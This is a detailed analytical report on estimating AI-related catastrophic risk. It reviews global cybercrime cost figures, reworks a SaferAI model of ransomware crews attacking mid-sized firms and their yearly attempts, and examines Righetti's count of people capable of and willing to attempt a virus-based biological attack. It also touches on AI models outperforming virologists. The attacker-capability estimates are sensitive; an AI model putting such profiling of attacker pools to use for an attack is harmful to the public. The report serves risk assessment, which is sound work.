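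Losses to individuals make up about $200 billion of this. The figure comes from an academic survey by Breen and colleagues, who asked about 10,000 American adults in the summer of 2020 about six kinds of cybercrime, including extortion and card fraud. They described each crime in plain language and asked victims how much they had lost. The average loss across all respondents, including those who weren't victims, was about $49 a year. Lukosiute and colleagues adjust this for inflation, divide by 30% because the six crimes covered only that share of cybercrime against individuals, and multiply by the adult population. They then scale the American total to the world by GDP.

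The estimate depends heavily on the 30% share, which Lukosiute and colleagues report had fallen to 14% by 2024. Using 14% instead would raise the losses to individuals to about $440 billion and the overall total to about $740 billion, which is still within their interval.

Costs to businesses add about another $200 billion, based on the previous edition of the British survey. In that edition, 43% of businesses had a breach, 16% of those suffered a negative outcome, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. Multiplying these figures gives about $730 per business. Lukosiute and colleagues triple this, because the survey asked only about the worst incident, and scale it up to the British and then the world economy. They acknowledge the tripling is a subjective judgement. Counting only the worst incident would give about $60 billion, while assuming all of a firm's roughly 20 attacks a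 year were equally bad would give about $1.2 trillion.

The remaining $100 billion is spending on defence. This is half of the roughly $200 billion that companies spend on cybersecurity, because the other half is assumed to go on responding to incidents that the business figure already includes.

Other totals differ widely, partly because they cover different crimes and costs and partly because their methods measure different things. Some of the largest come from a 2018 RAND study, whose three models give $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two estimate what businesses could lose if attacks succeeded, without allowing for how likely that is. The third takes the losses from about 900 incidents serious enough to enter a commercial database and applies them to whole industries. Lukosiute and colleagues have very low confidence in all three as measures of actual losses,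 since $22.5 trillion would be about 22% of the world economy. They also note that security vendors gain publicity from large numbers.

Uncertainty about underreporting can produce almost as wide a range from a single dataset. The FBI received complaints of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, which is equivalent to about $63 billion worldwide when scaled by GDP. If victims report 90% of losses, the worldwide total is about $70 billion, and if they report 10%, it is about $630 billion. Doyle and Moschetta compare the FBI's figure with the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's estimate of $442 billion in worldwide scam losses. The two would agree if victims reported about one dollar in seven, which is near the low end of the range of reporting rates above, though the two sources don't cover exactly the same crimes.

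Surveys avoid the reporting problem but are very sensitive to a few extreme answers. Florêncio and Herley calculate that in a survey of 1,000 people, one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the estimate for a population of 200 million. In a 2006 American survey of identity theft, researchers discarded two of about 5,000 answers as mistaken. Including them would have added $37.3 billion and tripled the result. Such errors don't cancel out, because people can exaggerate a loss without limit but can't report one below zero.

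Breen and colleagues' larger sample reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. One false claim of $50,000 among 10,000 people adds $5 to the average of $49 and about $21 billion to the worldwide total. The business figure is more fragile because fewer than 80 large companies supplied cost data, and a single very large employer could change the average considerably. DSIT has since stopped publishing average costs because it doesn't consider them robust and a few organisations can account for most of the total. In the latest edition, the median cost of a business's most disruptive breach was £0.

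Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a 20% rise in cybercrime would add $100 billion a year in damage, an amount that some AI developers have treated as catastrophic. The uncertainty interval for total damage runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so nobody could detect such a rise in the totals. They suggest watching narrower signs, such as AI-written code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in how many people fraud operations employ.

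## A worked count of ransomware crews and their attempts

None of these records gives the number of ransomware crews, but an analyst can estimate it by combining them with assumptions. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, did so in December 2025 as part of nine models of cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues print one of these models in full, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. They estimate that about ten crews each make about 200 attempts a year. They show every step, so readers can redo the calculation with other inputs.

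### The nine scenarios

Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations. They kept some common, realistic ones in which they expected AI to help the attacker, and dropped any that were too similar.

| Tier | Attack | Typical target |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and redirected invoices | Small and medium firms, regional banks |
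| OC2 | Data theft and extortion, using purchased passwords | Small and medium organisations with sensitive data |
| OC2 | Phishing to steal login details and sell them | Small and medium firms |
| OC3 | Flooding a website or service with traffic | Banks, retailers, telecoms companies |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Small and medium firms |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Large firms |
| OC4 | Sabotage | Regional electricity company |
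| OC4 | Sabotage | Electricity company serving several states |
| OC5 | Espionage | Large defence contractor |

For each scenario, Murray and colleagues estimate all four factors in the formula for yearly harm, usually as a most likely value with a 5th and a 95th percentile. The nine models don't add up to all cybercrime, because they often narrowed a scenario to make it easier to estimate. The method works only for attacks that already happen. If no amateurs attack uranium plants today, the baseline has zero actors and zero attempts, and multiplying it still gives zero, even if AI would make such attacks possible.

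The baseline describes attackers who get no useful help from AI, but a developer deciding on a release today needs a baseline that includes the AI models attackers already have. Murray and colleagues build theirs from past rates, case studies, police reports and security companies' figures, and an expert reviews each risk model. To test the review, they sent one expert twelve probabilities, after falsifying three of them and their supporting reasons. He disputed all three. The result is encouraging, but the test was small and covered probabilities of success, not counts of attackers. Murray and colleagues also worry that reviewers who receive a finished model will stay too close to its numbers.

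### From 700 affiliates to ten crews

The attacker in the published example is a crew of about ten people who have roughly $1 million and rent their ransomware from an operator. They break in through a flaw in software exposed to the internet, then encrypt the victim's files and threaten to publish stolen copies, a tactic called double extortion. The victims have 75 to 250 employees and $10 million to $50 million in revenue.

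Murray and colleagues find signs of about 80 ransomware operators but count affiliates for only eight. LockBit had 193 affiliates at its peak, so they assume 150 each for the three largest operators, which carry out 53% of attacks, and 50 each for the other five. That gives 3 × 150 + 5 × 50 = 700 affiliates. They then narrow the number down:

| Who is left | Share kept | Number | Basis for the share |
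|---|---|---|---|
| All affiliates | | 700 | Assumption guided by LockBit |
| Crews of about ten people | About a third | 200 | Assumption |
| Crews attacking firms of the right size | 40% | 80 | 39% of victims have this revenue |
| Crews using double extortion | 40% | 32 | One of several conflicting figures |
| Crews entering through a software flaw | 29% | About 10 | A survey of victims |

The last three shares are based on data about attacks or victims, not crews. Suppose all 200 crews attack firms of every size by every method, and 4.6% of each crew's attacks fit the scenario. All 200 crews then carry out such attacks, but the number of attacks is the same as if nine crews did nothing else. The ten crews are therefore best understood as full-time equivalents. That is fine for calculating harm, but it could understate the number of groups able to carry out this attack by a factor of about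 20.

The share for double extortion is the least reliable of the three. Murray and colleagues found reports that 83%, 93% and 96% of ransomware cases involve stolen data, and another that only 30% of cases with encryption do. They chose 40% because its source had the definition that was easiest to use. The final count would be about 19 crews with 83% and seven with 30%.

The starting number is also uncertain. If the 72 or so operators that Murray and colleagues left out had ten affiliates each, the total would roughly double to 1,400. The total also counts any affiliate who works for several operators more than once, which would make it too high.

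### How wide the range should be

Murray and colleagues give a 5th percentile of 1 crew and a 95th percentile of 40. For the low end, they assume that 10% of affiliates are ten-person crews, that 25% of those sometimes attack firms of the right size, and that 20% of those use double extortion. For the high end, the shares are 50%, 50% and 70%. They use 32% for entry through a software flaw in both cases:

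700 × 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.32 ≈ 1

700 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.32 ≈ 39

If each low share is a 5th percentile and the errors are independent, the chance that all three shares are that low is 1 in 8,000. When one share is low, another is usually middling or high, so the plausible range for the product is narrower than the gap between these two calculations.

A rough correction assumes that each share is log-normal (its logarithm follows a bell curve) and that the errors are independent. The three shares have ranges of 5-fold, 2-fold and 3.5-fold, which multiply to 35-fold. With independent errors, the combined range is found by squaring the logarithms of the three ranges, adding them, taking the square root and converting back from logarithms, which gives about 8.6-fold. The 90% interval is then about 2 to 20 crews, and the published range of 1 to 40 would cover more than 99% of the probability.

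However, both ends of the published range use the same 700 affiliates, as if that number were certain. If it could be three times too high or too low, the 90% interval for independent errors widens to about 1.4 to 31. The published range may be about right, because setting every share to its extreme happens to make up for ignoring the uncertainty about the 700. Correlated errors would widen the interval further, for example if large crews are more likely than lone affiliates to use double extortion.

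### Three estimates of the attempts

An attempt in this model begins when a crew launches an exploit at one vulnerable machine. Scanning the internet for such machines doesn't count. Murray and colleagues conclude that neither running costs nor a shortage of vulnerable firms limits the number of attempts, so they estimate it in three other ways:

| Method | Main inputs | Attempts per crew per year |
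|---|---|---|
| Working capacity | Six attackers, five person-days per attempt, then halved | 150 |
| Past successes | Three or four successes per person, ten people, 10% success rate | 350 |
| Income needed | Twelve ransoms, 10% success rate, 30% of victims pay | 400 |

To estimate how many attacks a crew can attempt, Murray and colleagues assume that half of attempts fail after a day's work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed. The average is 4.25 person-days, which they round up to five. If six of the crew's ten members work on attacks, the crew can make six attempts a week, or about 310 a year. Murray and colleagues think that is too many for a small crew, so they assume three a week, or about 150 a year.

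The income estimate assumes that a crew needs one ransom a month to stay motivated. Murray and colleagues offer no data for this.

They settle on 200 attempts, with a 5th percentile of 75 and a 95th percentile of 500, giving most weight to capacity. The low end is about a third of 200, and they set the high end somewhat above all three estimates.

The estimates from past successes and from income seem to support each other, but both assume the same success rate of 10%. If the true rate were 20%, the estimates would fall to 175 and 200. Murray and colleagues later calculate a rate of 6.4% by multiplying the chances of success at nine steps, from getting into the network (60%) to encrypting the files (80%). At that rate, the estimates rise to about 550 and 625, both above the 95th percentile.

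### Successes per crew or per person

The estimate from past successes has a bigger problem. LockBit had more than 2,500 victims in four years and about 190 affiliates, or about three victims per affiliate per year. Similar calculations give about six for RansomHub, another operator, and four or five for what remained of LockBit in 2025. Two convicted LockBit affiliates each averaged at least four to six attacks a year. Murray and colleagues conclude that each person has three or four successes a year. They divide that by the 10% success rate to get 35 attempts per person per year, then multiply by ten for the crew.

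But they define an affiliate as the whole crew, so three or four successes per affiliate is already the crew's total, and there is no reason to multiply it by ten. The estimate for each crew falls from 350 attempts a year to 35, which is less than half the 5th percentile. Ten crews would then make 350 attempts a year in total instead of 2,000.

Lowering the estimate to 35 probably overcorrects, because not every affiliate is a crew of ten. Murray and colleagues assume that the 700 affiliates include about 3,000 people, or roughly four per affiliate. If successes rise in proportion to the number of members, a crew of ten has about eight successes a year, which implies about 80 attempts.

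The LockBit average is probably also too low, because it treats all 190 affiliates as active for the full four years. If they stayed for one year on average, each had about 13 victims per active year instead of three. The records that police seized from LockBit also suggest a higher rate, with about 11 negotiations a year per affiliate that negotiated at all. At a 10% success rate, 11 to 13 successes a year imply 110 to 130 attempts per affiliate, and presumably more for a larger crew. An estimate of 200 is therefore still reasonable, although multiplying by ten is not a good argument for it.

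### What the totals imply

Ten crews, each making 200 attempts a year, launch 2,000 attacks. At a 6.4% success rate, 128 of them succeed technically, and about 38 of the 128 victims pay. Murray and colleagues put the average damage at about $800,000 per success, made up of $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 in ransom, averaged over victims who pay and those who don't. Total damage is about $102 million a year.

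These figures come from multiplying most likely values, but the formula for expected harm needs averages. The average is higher than the most likely value when a distribution has a long upper tail. With the type of curve that Murray and colleagues use for quantities, a peak at 10 crews and a 95th percentile of 40 imply an average of about 18. Using that average for the number of crews would by itself raise the number of attacks to 3,600. Murray and colleagues note that the $102 million comes from simple multiplication, not from their full simulation.

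Leak sites offer a rough check on the 128 successes. They listed roughly 7,700 victims in the year from April 2025, and applying the model's shares for firm size, double extortion and entry through a software flaw leaves about 360. Ten-person crews make up two-sevenths of the model's affiliates and two-thirds of its people, so they might account for 100 to 240 of these victims, a range that includes the model's 128. The check uses the model's own shares, so it can't reveal errors in them, and leak sites leave out many victims who pay.

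Even a perfect count of successes wouldn't confirm the number of attempts, since 400 attempts with a 32% success rate would also produce 128 successes. Murray and colleagues calculate that SonicWall's 493 million attempts would mean about 160,000 a year for each person working as an affiliate, but don't use the figure. Companies that investigate break-ins could provide better evidence if they recorded failed exploits along with the victim's size. Police who seize a crew's chat logs could count its attempts directly.

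Murray and colleagues make two financial checks of their own. In their model, each crew collects about $2.1 million in ransoms a year, or $210,000 per member. They estimate each member keeps perhaps $150,000 after costs, which they consider plausible given an assumed salary of $30,000 for a Russian cybersecurity professional. They then suppose that all 3,000 people collect about $210,000 each, which gives roughly $600 million in ransoms worldwide. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the 2024 total at $813 million.

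The worldwide check doesn't test whether there are ten crews, because it multiplies ransoms per person by 3,000 people and would give the same result with two crews or 40. The result is also sensitive to the size of the ransom. LockBit's attacks in the United States brought in an average of about $53,000 each, and using that figure instead of $165,000 would cut the worldwide total to about $190 million.

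The total damage from cybercrime is even less useful as a check, because $102 million is 0.02% of the roughly $500 billion a year that Lukosiute and colleagues estimate.

### Why publish such uncertain numbers

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that much of the data they wanted isn't public. Attackers reveal little, and mostly about their successes, while victims keep attacks quiet to protect their reputations. Sources often give very different figures for the same statistic. For example, the average ransom payment across companies of all sizes was about $550,000 in one source and $3.9 million in another. Murray and colleagues therefore use wide intervals and expert review, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

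SaferAI's later post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* says that the organisation hasn't yet tested its models against real incidents, but defends publishing them with an example from nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic attempt to calculate the probability of reactor accidents. The study drew heavy criticism, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had also found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with such events. SaferAI argues that explicit numbers, even poor ones, let critics identify exactly which assumption they reject.

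In the comments on the post, a reader named Fabien questions multiplying the factors together, since this treats them as independent. If an attack becomes very profitable, attempts may soar, and if losses mount, defenders will spend more. The model misses both effects. Fabien would rather ask experts directly how much damage they expect in a year. SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier, and that with a broad question each expert may imagine a different scenario. It agrees that ignoring how the factors affect each other is a serious weakness, and hopes to ask both kinds of question and compare the answers.

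The ransomware example gives both sides some support. Readers can spot the mistaken multiplication by ten only because Murray and colleagues printed each step, and a panel asked for a single damage figure could have made the same mistake unnoticed. But the income estimate shows that Fabien's objection matters in practice. It assumes a crew needs twelve ransoms a year, so if AI doubled the success rate, the crew would need only half as many attempts. Fabien instead expects higher profits to lead to more attempts. A baseline count can't settle which is right, because it describes only how often crews try at today's success rate.

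## A worked count of people able and willing to attempt a biological attack

The ransomware model starts from known affiliates, but nobody is known to have deliberately caused an epidemic, so there is no similar list of attackers. Righetti starts from the general population and narrows it to the people who could make and release a virus about as complex as influenza, and who would try.

### From degrees to a population

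Righetti starts with the United States because its statistics are detailed. American universities award about 10,000 biology doctorates a year, but only roughly a quarter to a third are in fields that teach the relevant laboratory skills. They also award about 435,000 bachelor's degrees a year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The third group is everyone else, about 4 million people for each year of birth.

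About 45 yearly cohorts are of working age, but fewer people took these degrees in past decades, and older biologists may have lost their skills or learned techniques that are now outdated. Righetti therefore treats the doctorates as equivalent to 16 full cohorts and the bachelor's degrees to 25.

Equipping a makeshift laboratory would cost between $10,000 and $100,000. Based on data about Americans' net worth, Righetti assumes that 60% of the first two groups and 30% of the third could pay for it. The estimate then multiplies the US figure by 3.5 or 4 to get a worldwide figure. The United States has only about 4% of the world's people, but a much larger share of its universities, researchers and wealth.

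| | Laboratory biology doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans per yearly cohort | 2,600 | 435,000 | 4 million |
| Effective number of cohorts | 16 | 25 | 40 |
| Share who could afford the equipment | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Multiplier for the world | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Product | 87,000 | 23 million | 192 million |
| Final estimate | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
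| 90% interval | 40,000–400,000 | 10–40 million | 100–400 million |

The final estimate for doctorates is well above the product because Righetti raised it after comparing it with private sources. Readers can't check this step because the appendix on it is redacted.

The multiplier for science graduates is also debatable. One count of new graduates in eleven leading countries gives a multiplier of 11, or 3.6 without China and India. Righetti considers 11 too high because it doesn't account for wealth, but a multiplier of 3.5 includes few Chinese and Indian graduates, many of whom presumably have $10,000. Using 11 instead of 3.5 would raise the estimate from 23 million graduates to about 72 million. One reviewer asked why attackers couldn't take out a loan. Dropping the wealth condition would make the first two groups two-thirds larger.

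These errors are small compared with those that follow. The 90% interval for the number of science graduates spans a factor of 4, while the intervals for their success in the laboratory and their willingness to try span factors of 40 and 100, respectively.

### How long people keep trying

Someone who works on a virus for a year is more likely to succeed than someone who gives up after six weeks. Righetti estimates that, among people who put in at least a month, about half give up with each doubling of the time spent. The share of them still trying after t months is therefore 1/t, so of 100 people who last a month, 50 last two months, 25 last four and about 8 last a year. The 90% interval for the share who last a year is wide, from 2% to 30%.

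The evidence comes partly from Rose Hadshar, who used public reports to estimate how long 13 CBRN plots lasted. At least 46% lasted three months and at least 23% lasted a year. Among 14 plots by lone attackers, mostly with explosives, at least 67% lasted three months but only 7% are known to have lasted a year. These are minimum figures because many plots ended in arrest, and the plotters might otherwise have continued. But like the databases, the sample underrepresents people who gave up early.

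Righetti also looks at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses. In one study, 48% said they had kept a resolution for a year. Resolutions are easier to keep than a plan to build a weapon, so 48% is at best an upper limit on the share of people who would stick with such a plan.

Smith and colleagues found an average of 1,900 days for lone attackers, which doesn't necessarily contradict this estimate, because Righetti counts only months of sustained effort.

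How long people persist strongly affects how many succeed. In a survey of specialists and forecasters, the median estimates of a science graduate's chance of making the virus were 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. If people give up at the rate Righetti assumes, and nobody succeeds in under three months, about 1% of all who start will succeed. More than half of those successes come from the 8% who last a year.

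In Righetti's hypothetical trial of AI help, participants have three months and are paid for success, so few would be expected to drop out. Only about a third of real attackers would last that long, so an 11% success rate in the trial would correspond to under 4% of all attackers who start, plus any who succeed after three months. Righetti applies the full 11% to everyone who starts, which may be too high.

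### From 220 million people to about 89,000

Specialists disagree strongly about how hard it is to make a virus. Some of those Righetti interviewed thought even biologists with doctorates would struggle outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources and courses. In 2025, Righetti knew of no public study that had tested novices in a laboratory.

Three indirect sources give very different success rates. A 2024 report by Rose and colleagues, based on 12 experts' judgement, gives 55–75% for highly skilled people and 0–5% for novices. The survey implies about 11% for doctorates and 1% for science graduates, after allowing for people who give up. Error rates in other technical work, such as surgery and flying, suggest roughly 13% and 0.02%. Righetti settles on 20% for doctorates, 1% for science graduates and 0.05% for everyone else.

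People who could make a virus in a good laboratory might still fail to obtain materials, set up their own laboratory or avoid the police. Righetti separately estimates the chance of overcoming these obstacles, using comparisons whose success rates again vary widely. Only 2 of 32 plots to assassinate a US president since the Second World War (6%) injured the target, while 18 of 23 sophisticated heists (78%) succeeded.

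| | Laboratory biology doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) |
| Would overcome the practical obstacles | 65% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
| Capable people | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |

The bottom row shows the products of the best guesses, which add up to about 98,000 people. Righetti's simulation, which draws values from the full ranges, gives 89,000, with a 90% interval of 23,000 to 405,000.

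The summary tables in the GovAI report mislabel the row on practical obstacles. Righetti describes it as the share who "would still be caught" or stopped, but the calculation uses it as the share who succeed. If the label were correct, 65% of people with doctorates and 26% of the others would fail, and the capable pool would be about 230,000. Trained biologists would also fail more often than beginners, which is the opposite of what Righetti argues. The figures are therefore best read as success rates.

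The success rate for the two less trained groups is also inconsistent. Righetti raises the estimate from about 20% to 50%, reasoning that people good enough to succeed in the laboratory are probably also better than average at the practical side, but the table gives 26%. A 50% rate would make the pool about 170,000, close to the three groups' total of 171,000 in Righetti's detailed table. That table and the headline figure of 89,000 may come from different versions of the model, or one may show averages and the other a median.

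The result is the expected number of successes if everyone tried, and it depends on how long they would keep trying. If all 20 million science graduates kept trying for a year, 7% of them would succeed in the laboratory instead of 1%, and the number of capable graduates would rise from 52,000 to 364,000.

### Kevin Esvelt's count

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, separately estimated the number of experts in 2022 congressional testimony, which Righetti cites. He noted that the United States awards 125 doctorates in virology a year, about a third of the world total, and thought at least four times as many people with related degrees had similar skills. That makes at least 500 new experts a year in the United States and 1,500 worldwide. He assumed 20 yearly cohorts, which brings the total to about 30,000.

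Righetti starts with five times as many doctorates but assumes that only 20% could make the virus, which also gives 30,000. The two estimates differ mainly in that Esvelt counts only people he believes already have the skills, while Righetti includes people who might acquire them with practice and then applies a lower success rate. Practical obstacles reduce Righetti's 30,000 to 19,500, and the two less trained groups then add 78,000.

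The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely on American degree statistics and Righetti uses Esvelt's one-third share as one source for the world multiplier. The match also depends on the 20% success rate, for which Righetti gives an interval of 5% to 50%.

Other virologists think Esvelt's count is too high. In response to his testimony, Angela Rasmussen said that there are thousands of virologists but far fewer with these skills, and that she had spent half her doctorate trying to get one such experiment to work.

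Esvelt's published numbers range from zero to tens of thousands, largely because they measure different things. In testimony to the House of Representatives, Esvelt (2021) said that as far as anyone knew, no actors had access to a credible pandemic weapon, but that thousands were likely to gain access in the near future. Access here means both knowing of a virus that would cause a new pandemic and having a sample of it. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) forecast that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information needed to start a pandemic on their own. In July 2024, Esvelt told the Senate that thousands of people could already make infectious viruses (*Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, 2024). This last figure is the most comparable with Righetti's count, which includes anyone able to make and release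 a virus, whether or not it would spread.

### How many would try

Righetti has four sources of evidence for how often people would put in the month of work that counts as an attempt:

| Basis | Attempts per million people per year | How Righetti uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Past CBRN cases | About 0.01 | Estimate |
| Plots against US presidents | About 0.1 | Estimate |
| Extreme beliefs | 0.00002–0.01 | Lower limit |
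| Survey answers | Up to 100 | Upper limit |

**Past CBRN cases** are the most closely related. The main text of Righetti's report gets a rate of 0.01 per million person-years from two attempts in 200 million person-years. But 20 million graduates over 30 years make 600 million person-years, which would lower the rate to about 0.003. The appendix also gets 0.01, but by dividing the 6.5 graduates estimated from the Maryland database by 630 million person-years.

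The 6.5 people wanted biological agents of some kind, but most may not have wanted an epidemic. One of Righetti's reviewers objected that most historical bioterrorists weren't trying to kill 10,000 people. However, the database misses many early plots, and some of the people it records might have chosen a contagious virus if they could have made one.

**Other rare violence** provides more cases but less similarity. The rates below come from figures in Righetti's appendix:

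| Type of violence | Cases | Per million people per year |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots who tried to crash deliberately | 6 from 1970 to 2024 | 0.33 (pilots only) |
| American serial killers | 768 at the 1980s peak, 117 in the early 2010s | 0.33, falling to 0.05 |
| American mass shootings | 845 from 1976 to 2018 | 0.08 |
| American mass shootings in public places | 158 from 1976 to 2018 | 0.015 |
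| Plots to assassinate a US president | 32 since the Second World War | 0.0025 |

Each comparison is imperfect. A pilot who deliberately crashes a plane is a trained professional willing to kill strangers, but already controls the aircraft and needs only minutes. Mass shooters also kill indiscriminately, but they can prepare much faster, and the American rate is four to six times that of the rest of the world. A presidential assassin may plan for months, but has one target and often a political aim. Righetti thinks attempts to start an epidemic are probably at least ten times rarer than most of these crimes.

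The assassination rate in Righetti's main text is about 30 times too high. The main text gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million, while the appendix gives one plot per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million. The appendix is right, because the 32 plots were spread over about 14 billion person-years (an average of 175 million American adults over nearly 80 years).

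Righetti estimates how often people with extreme beliefs would try to cause an epidemic in the United States. From the size of online communities, Righetti guesses that about 0.2% of American adults might tell a pollster that they hold beliefs that could justify an epidemic, such as a hatred of humanity. Surveys of other movements suggest that a few per cent of those people would support violence. Between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 600,000 of these supporters would act on that support in a given year, and 10–50% of those who act might choose to cause an epidemic. The median estimate is one attempt every ten years, or about 0.0005 per million people per year.

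People joke and exaggerate online, so the estimate in the first step could be much too high. But the calculation covers only three ideologies and leaves out anyone who acts for personal reasons. For example, Bruce Ivins, the scientist suspected of sending the 2001 anthrax letters, may have wanted to win support for his vaccine research. Because of these omissions, Righetti treats the result as a lower limit.

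**Survey answers** reach 100 per million, even for people with only a bachelor's degree. Righetti gives them little weight and suspects some respondents misread the question.

Righetti's final best guesses are 0.3 per million for doctorates, 0.03 for science graduates and 0.01 for everyone else. The rate for science graduates has an interval of 0.003 to 0.3 and is about halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between the two main estimates of 0.01 and 0.1. Correcting the assassination rate from 0.1 to 0.0025 would lower that midpoint to 0.005.

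The appendix gives a very different estimate from the main text. Averaging the evidence from past incidents and from beliefs, it estimates that one person in a billion, or 0.001 per million, would try in a given year. The top of its 90% interval is 0.02 per million, below the 0.03 used for science graduates.

The recorded cases could support a rate of 0.03 if all 6.5 graduates would have wanted an epidemic and two more attempts went unrecorded for each of theirs. They could also support 0.001 if only one in ten would have wanted an epidemic and no attempts went unrecorded. The first set of assumptions seems less likely, so 0.03 suits a cautious estimate better than a best guess.

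### A yearly chance of about 1%

Multiplying the number of capable people in each group by the group's rate of attempts gives the yearly chance of an attack by someone able to carry it out. For people with doctorates, this is 19,500 × 0.3 per million, or 0.59%. Science graduates add 0.16% and everyone else adds 0.03%, for a total of 0.77%. Righetti's simulation gives about 1%, with a 90% interval of 0.1% to 8%. The virus might still fail to spread, so the chance of an epidemic is lower.

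If the rates for all three groups were 30 times lower, in line with the appendix, the yearly chance of an attack would be about 0.03%, or roughly one attack every 4,000 years instead of one every 130.

The same rates can be checked by applying them to whole populations, including people who would fail. They imply 0.045 attempts a year by people with doctorates, 0.6 by science graduates and 2 by everyone else. At today's population, that is about 80 attempts worldwide from 1993 to 2024. The Maryland database lists only 13 individuals who sought any biological agent other than a toxin in that period.

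The gap is smaller than it looks, because people who gave up early would probably leave no record. Righetti's perseverance estimate implies that only about seven of the 80 would have kept going for a year. Most of the 80 would also be people without science degrees, who contribute very little to the risk. The chosen rates are therefore consistent with the record, but only if most attempts went unnoticed.

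### Whether skilled people are more willing

In the model, people with laboratory doctorates make up less than 0.1% of the population but account for about three-quarters of the yearly chance of an attack. This is partly because Righetti assumes they are ten times as likely to try as science graduates. If both groups tried at the graduates' rate of 0.03, the yearly chance would fall from 0.77% to 0.24%.

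The argument for a higher rate is that biologists are more aware that an attack is possible and have more reason to expect success. Someone who expects a 20% chance of success after three months of work has more reason to start than someone who expects a 1% chance after a year. Ivins is the obvious example of an expert suspect, but one case can't settle the question. Four of Righetti's reviewers argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to become radicalised, partly because they tend to be better off, while two argued the opposite. A tenfold difference seems a lot to assume.

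Skill and intent may also be related within each group. In the model, people who try have the same chance of success as the average member of their group. Research on lone terrorists finds that many are incompetent and make careless mistakes, which would make the estimate too high. But people willing to spend months on a virus may be unusually determined, which would make it too low. Righetti suggests modeling the link between skill and intent formally in future work.

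### Whether the model undercounts hands-on skill

Much laboratory skill comes from practice and is hard to write down. Sceptics argue that beginners are therefore much less likely to succeed than published instructions would suggest. They point to state weapons programmes that struggled despite trained staff, and to Aum Shinrikyo's failures. A skilled researcher in a leading laboratory reportedly needed six months of practice for one procedure the sect attempted.

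Righetti replies that many of these examples date from the 1980s and 1990s, and that equipment and methods have since become simpler. AI may also supply some of the missing knowledge. Pannu (2025) told Congress that some language models now outperform expert virologists on a test that includes practical and visual knowledge. This result is good evidence that a model can give useful advice, but the test doesn't measure whether a beginner can follow it in a laboratory.

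The objection affects the size of the capable pool much more than the chance of an attack. Suppose science graduates succeed 0.02% of the time, as error rates from other work suggest, and the success rate for everyone else without a doctorate falls by the same factor of 50. The pool drops from 98,000 to about 21,000, but the yearly chance of an attack drops only from 0.77% to 0.59%, because people with doctorates account for most of that chance. If their success rate also falls to 5%, the low end of Righetti's range, the yearly chance is about 0.15%.

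### Whether attackers would choose something easier

Most people who want to kill can do it with a gun, a knife or a bomb. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the average American mass shooter as a lone man in his mid-30s with no particular expertise or resources, and asks whether he would use a biological weapon instead of bullets. Organised groups have also had reason to avoid contagious agents, which could kill their own supporters. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State had their scientists work on chemical weapons and anthrax.

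However, people who act alone have fewer supporters to protect, and some may want a weapon because it is new and shocking. Esvelt argues in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that people who want to destroy all human life are more common than one might think.

How much attackers' preference for guns should lower the estimate depends on the evidence behind the rate. A rate based on CBRN cases already reflects that preference, because people who chose guns were never counted, so reducing it further would count the preference twice. A rate based on shootings does need to be reduced. Dividing the public mass shooting rate of 0.015 per million by ten gives 0.0015 per million, whereas Righetti uses 0.03 per million for science graduates, which is twice the rate before division.

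That comparison is somewhat unfair to Righetti, since the shootings are completed attacks, while a month of work is enough to count as an attempt to make a virus. If one in twelve people who try keeps going for a year, the rate falls from 0.03 per million to 0.0025 per million, which is much closer to the reduced rate for shootings.

The preference for easier weapons may also change over time. Aum Shinrikyo turned to sarin after several failed attempts to make biological agents, so its choice depended partly on how hard each weapon was to make. A rate estimated from decades when viruses were very hard to make could be too low once they become easier to make.

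## Surveys of experts and forecasters

Both worked counts rest on judgements by a single author or team, such as Righetti's assumption that laboratory biologists are ten times as likely to attempt an attack as other science graduates. In expert elicitation, an analyst instead asks a group of specialists for estimates and combines their answers.

### How elicitation works

In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts first answer alone. An organiser then shows everyone the group's answers and reasons, usually without names, and the experts revise their own answers. Answering alone first makes it harder for a senior or talkative member to sway the rest.

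The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi method. For each quantity, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the percentage chance that the true value lies between those two. They then discuss their reasons and answer again in private. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*). The organisers combine the final answers mathematically.

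Surveys need to ask for a percentage confidence in each range because people mean different things by "plausible". Suppose two experts both say a crew makes 50 to 200 attempts a year, but one is 90% sure and the other only 60%. If the second expert's uncertainty is log-normal, the equivalent 90% interval is about 26 to 390.

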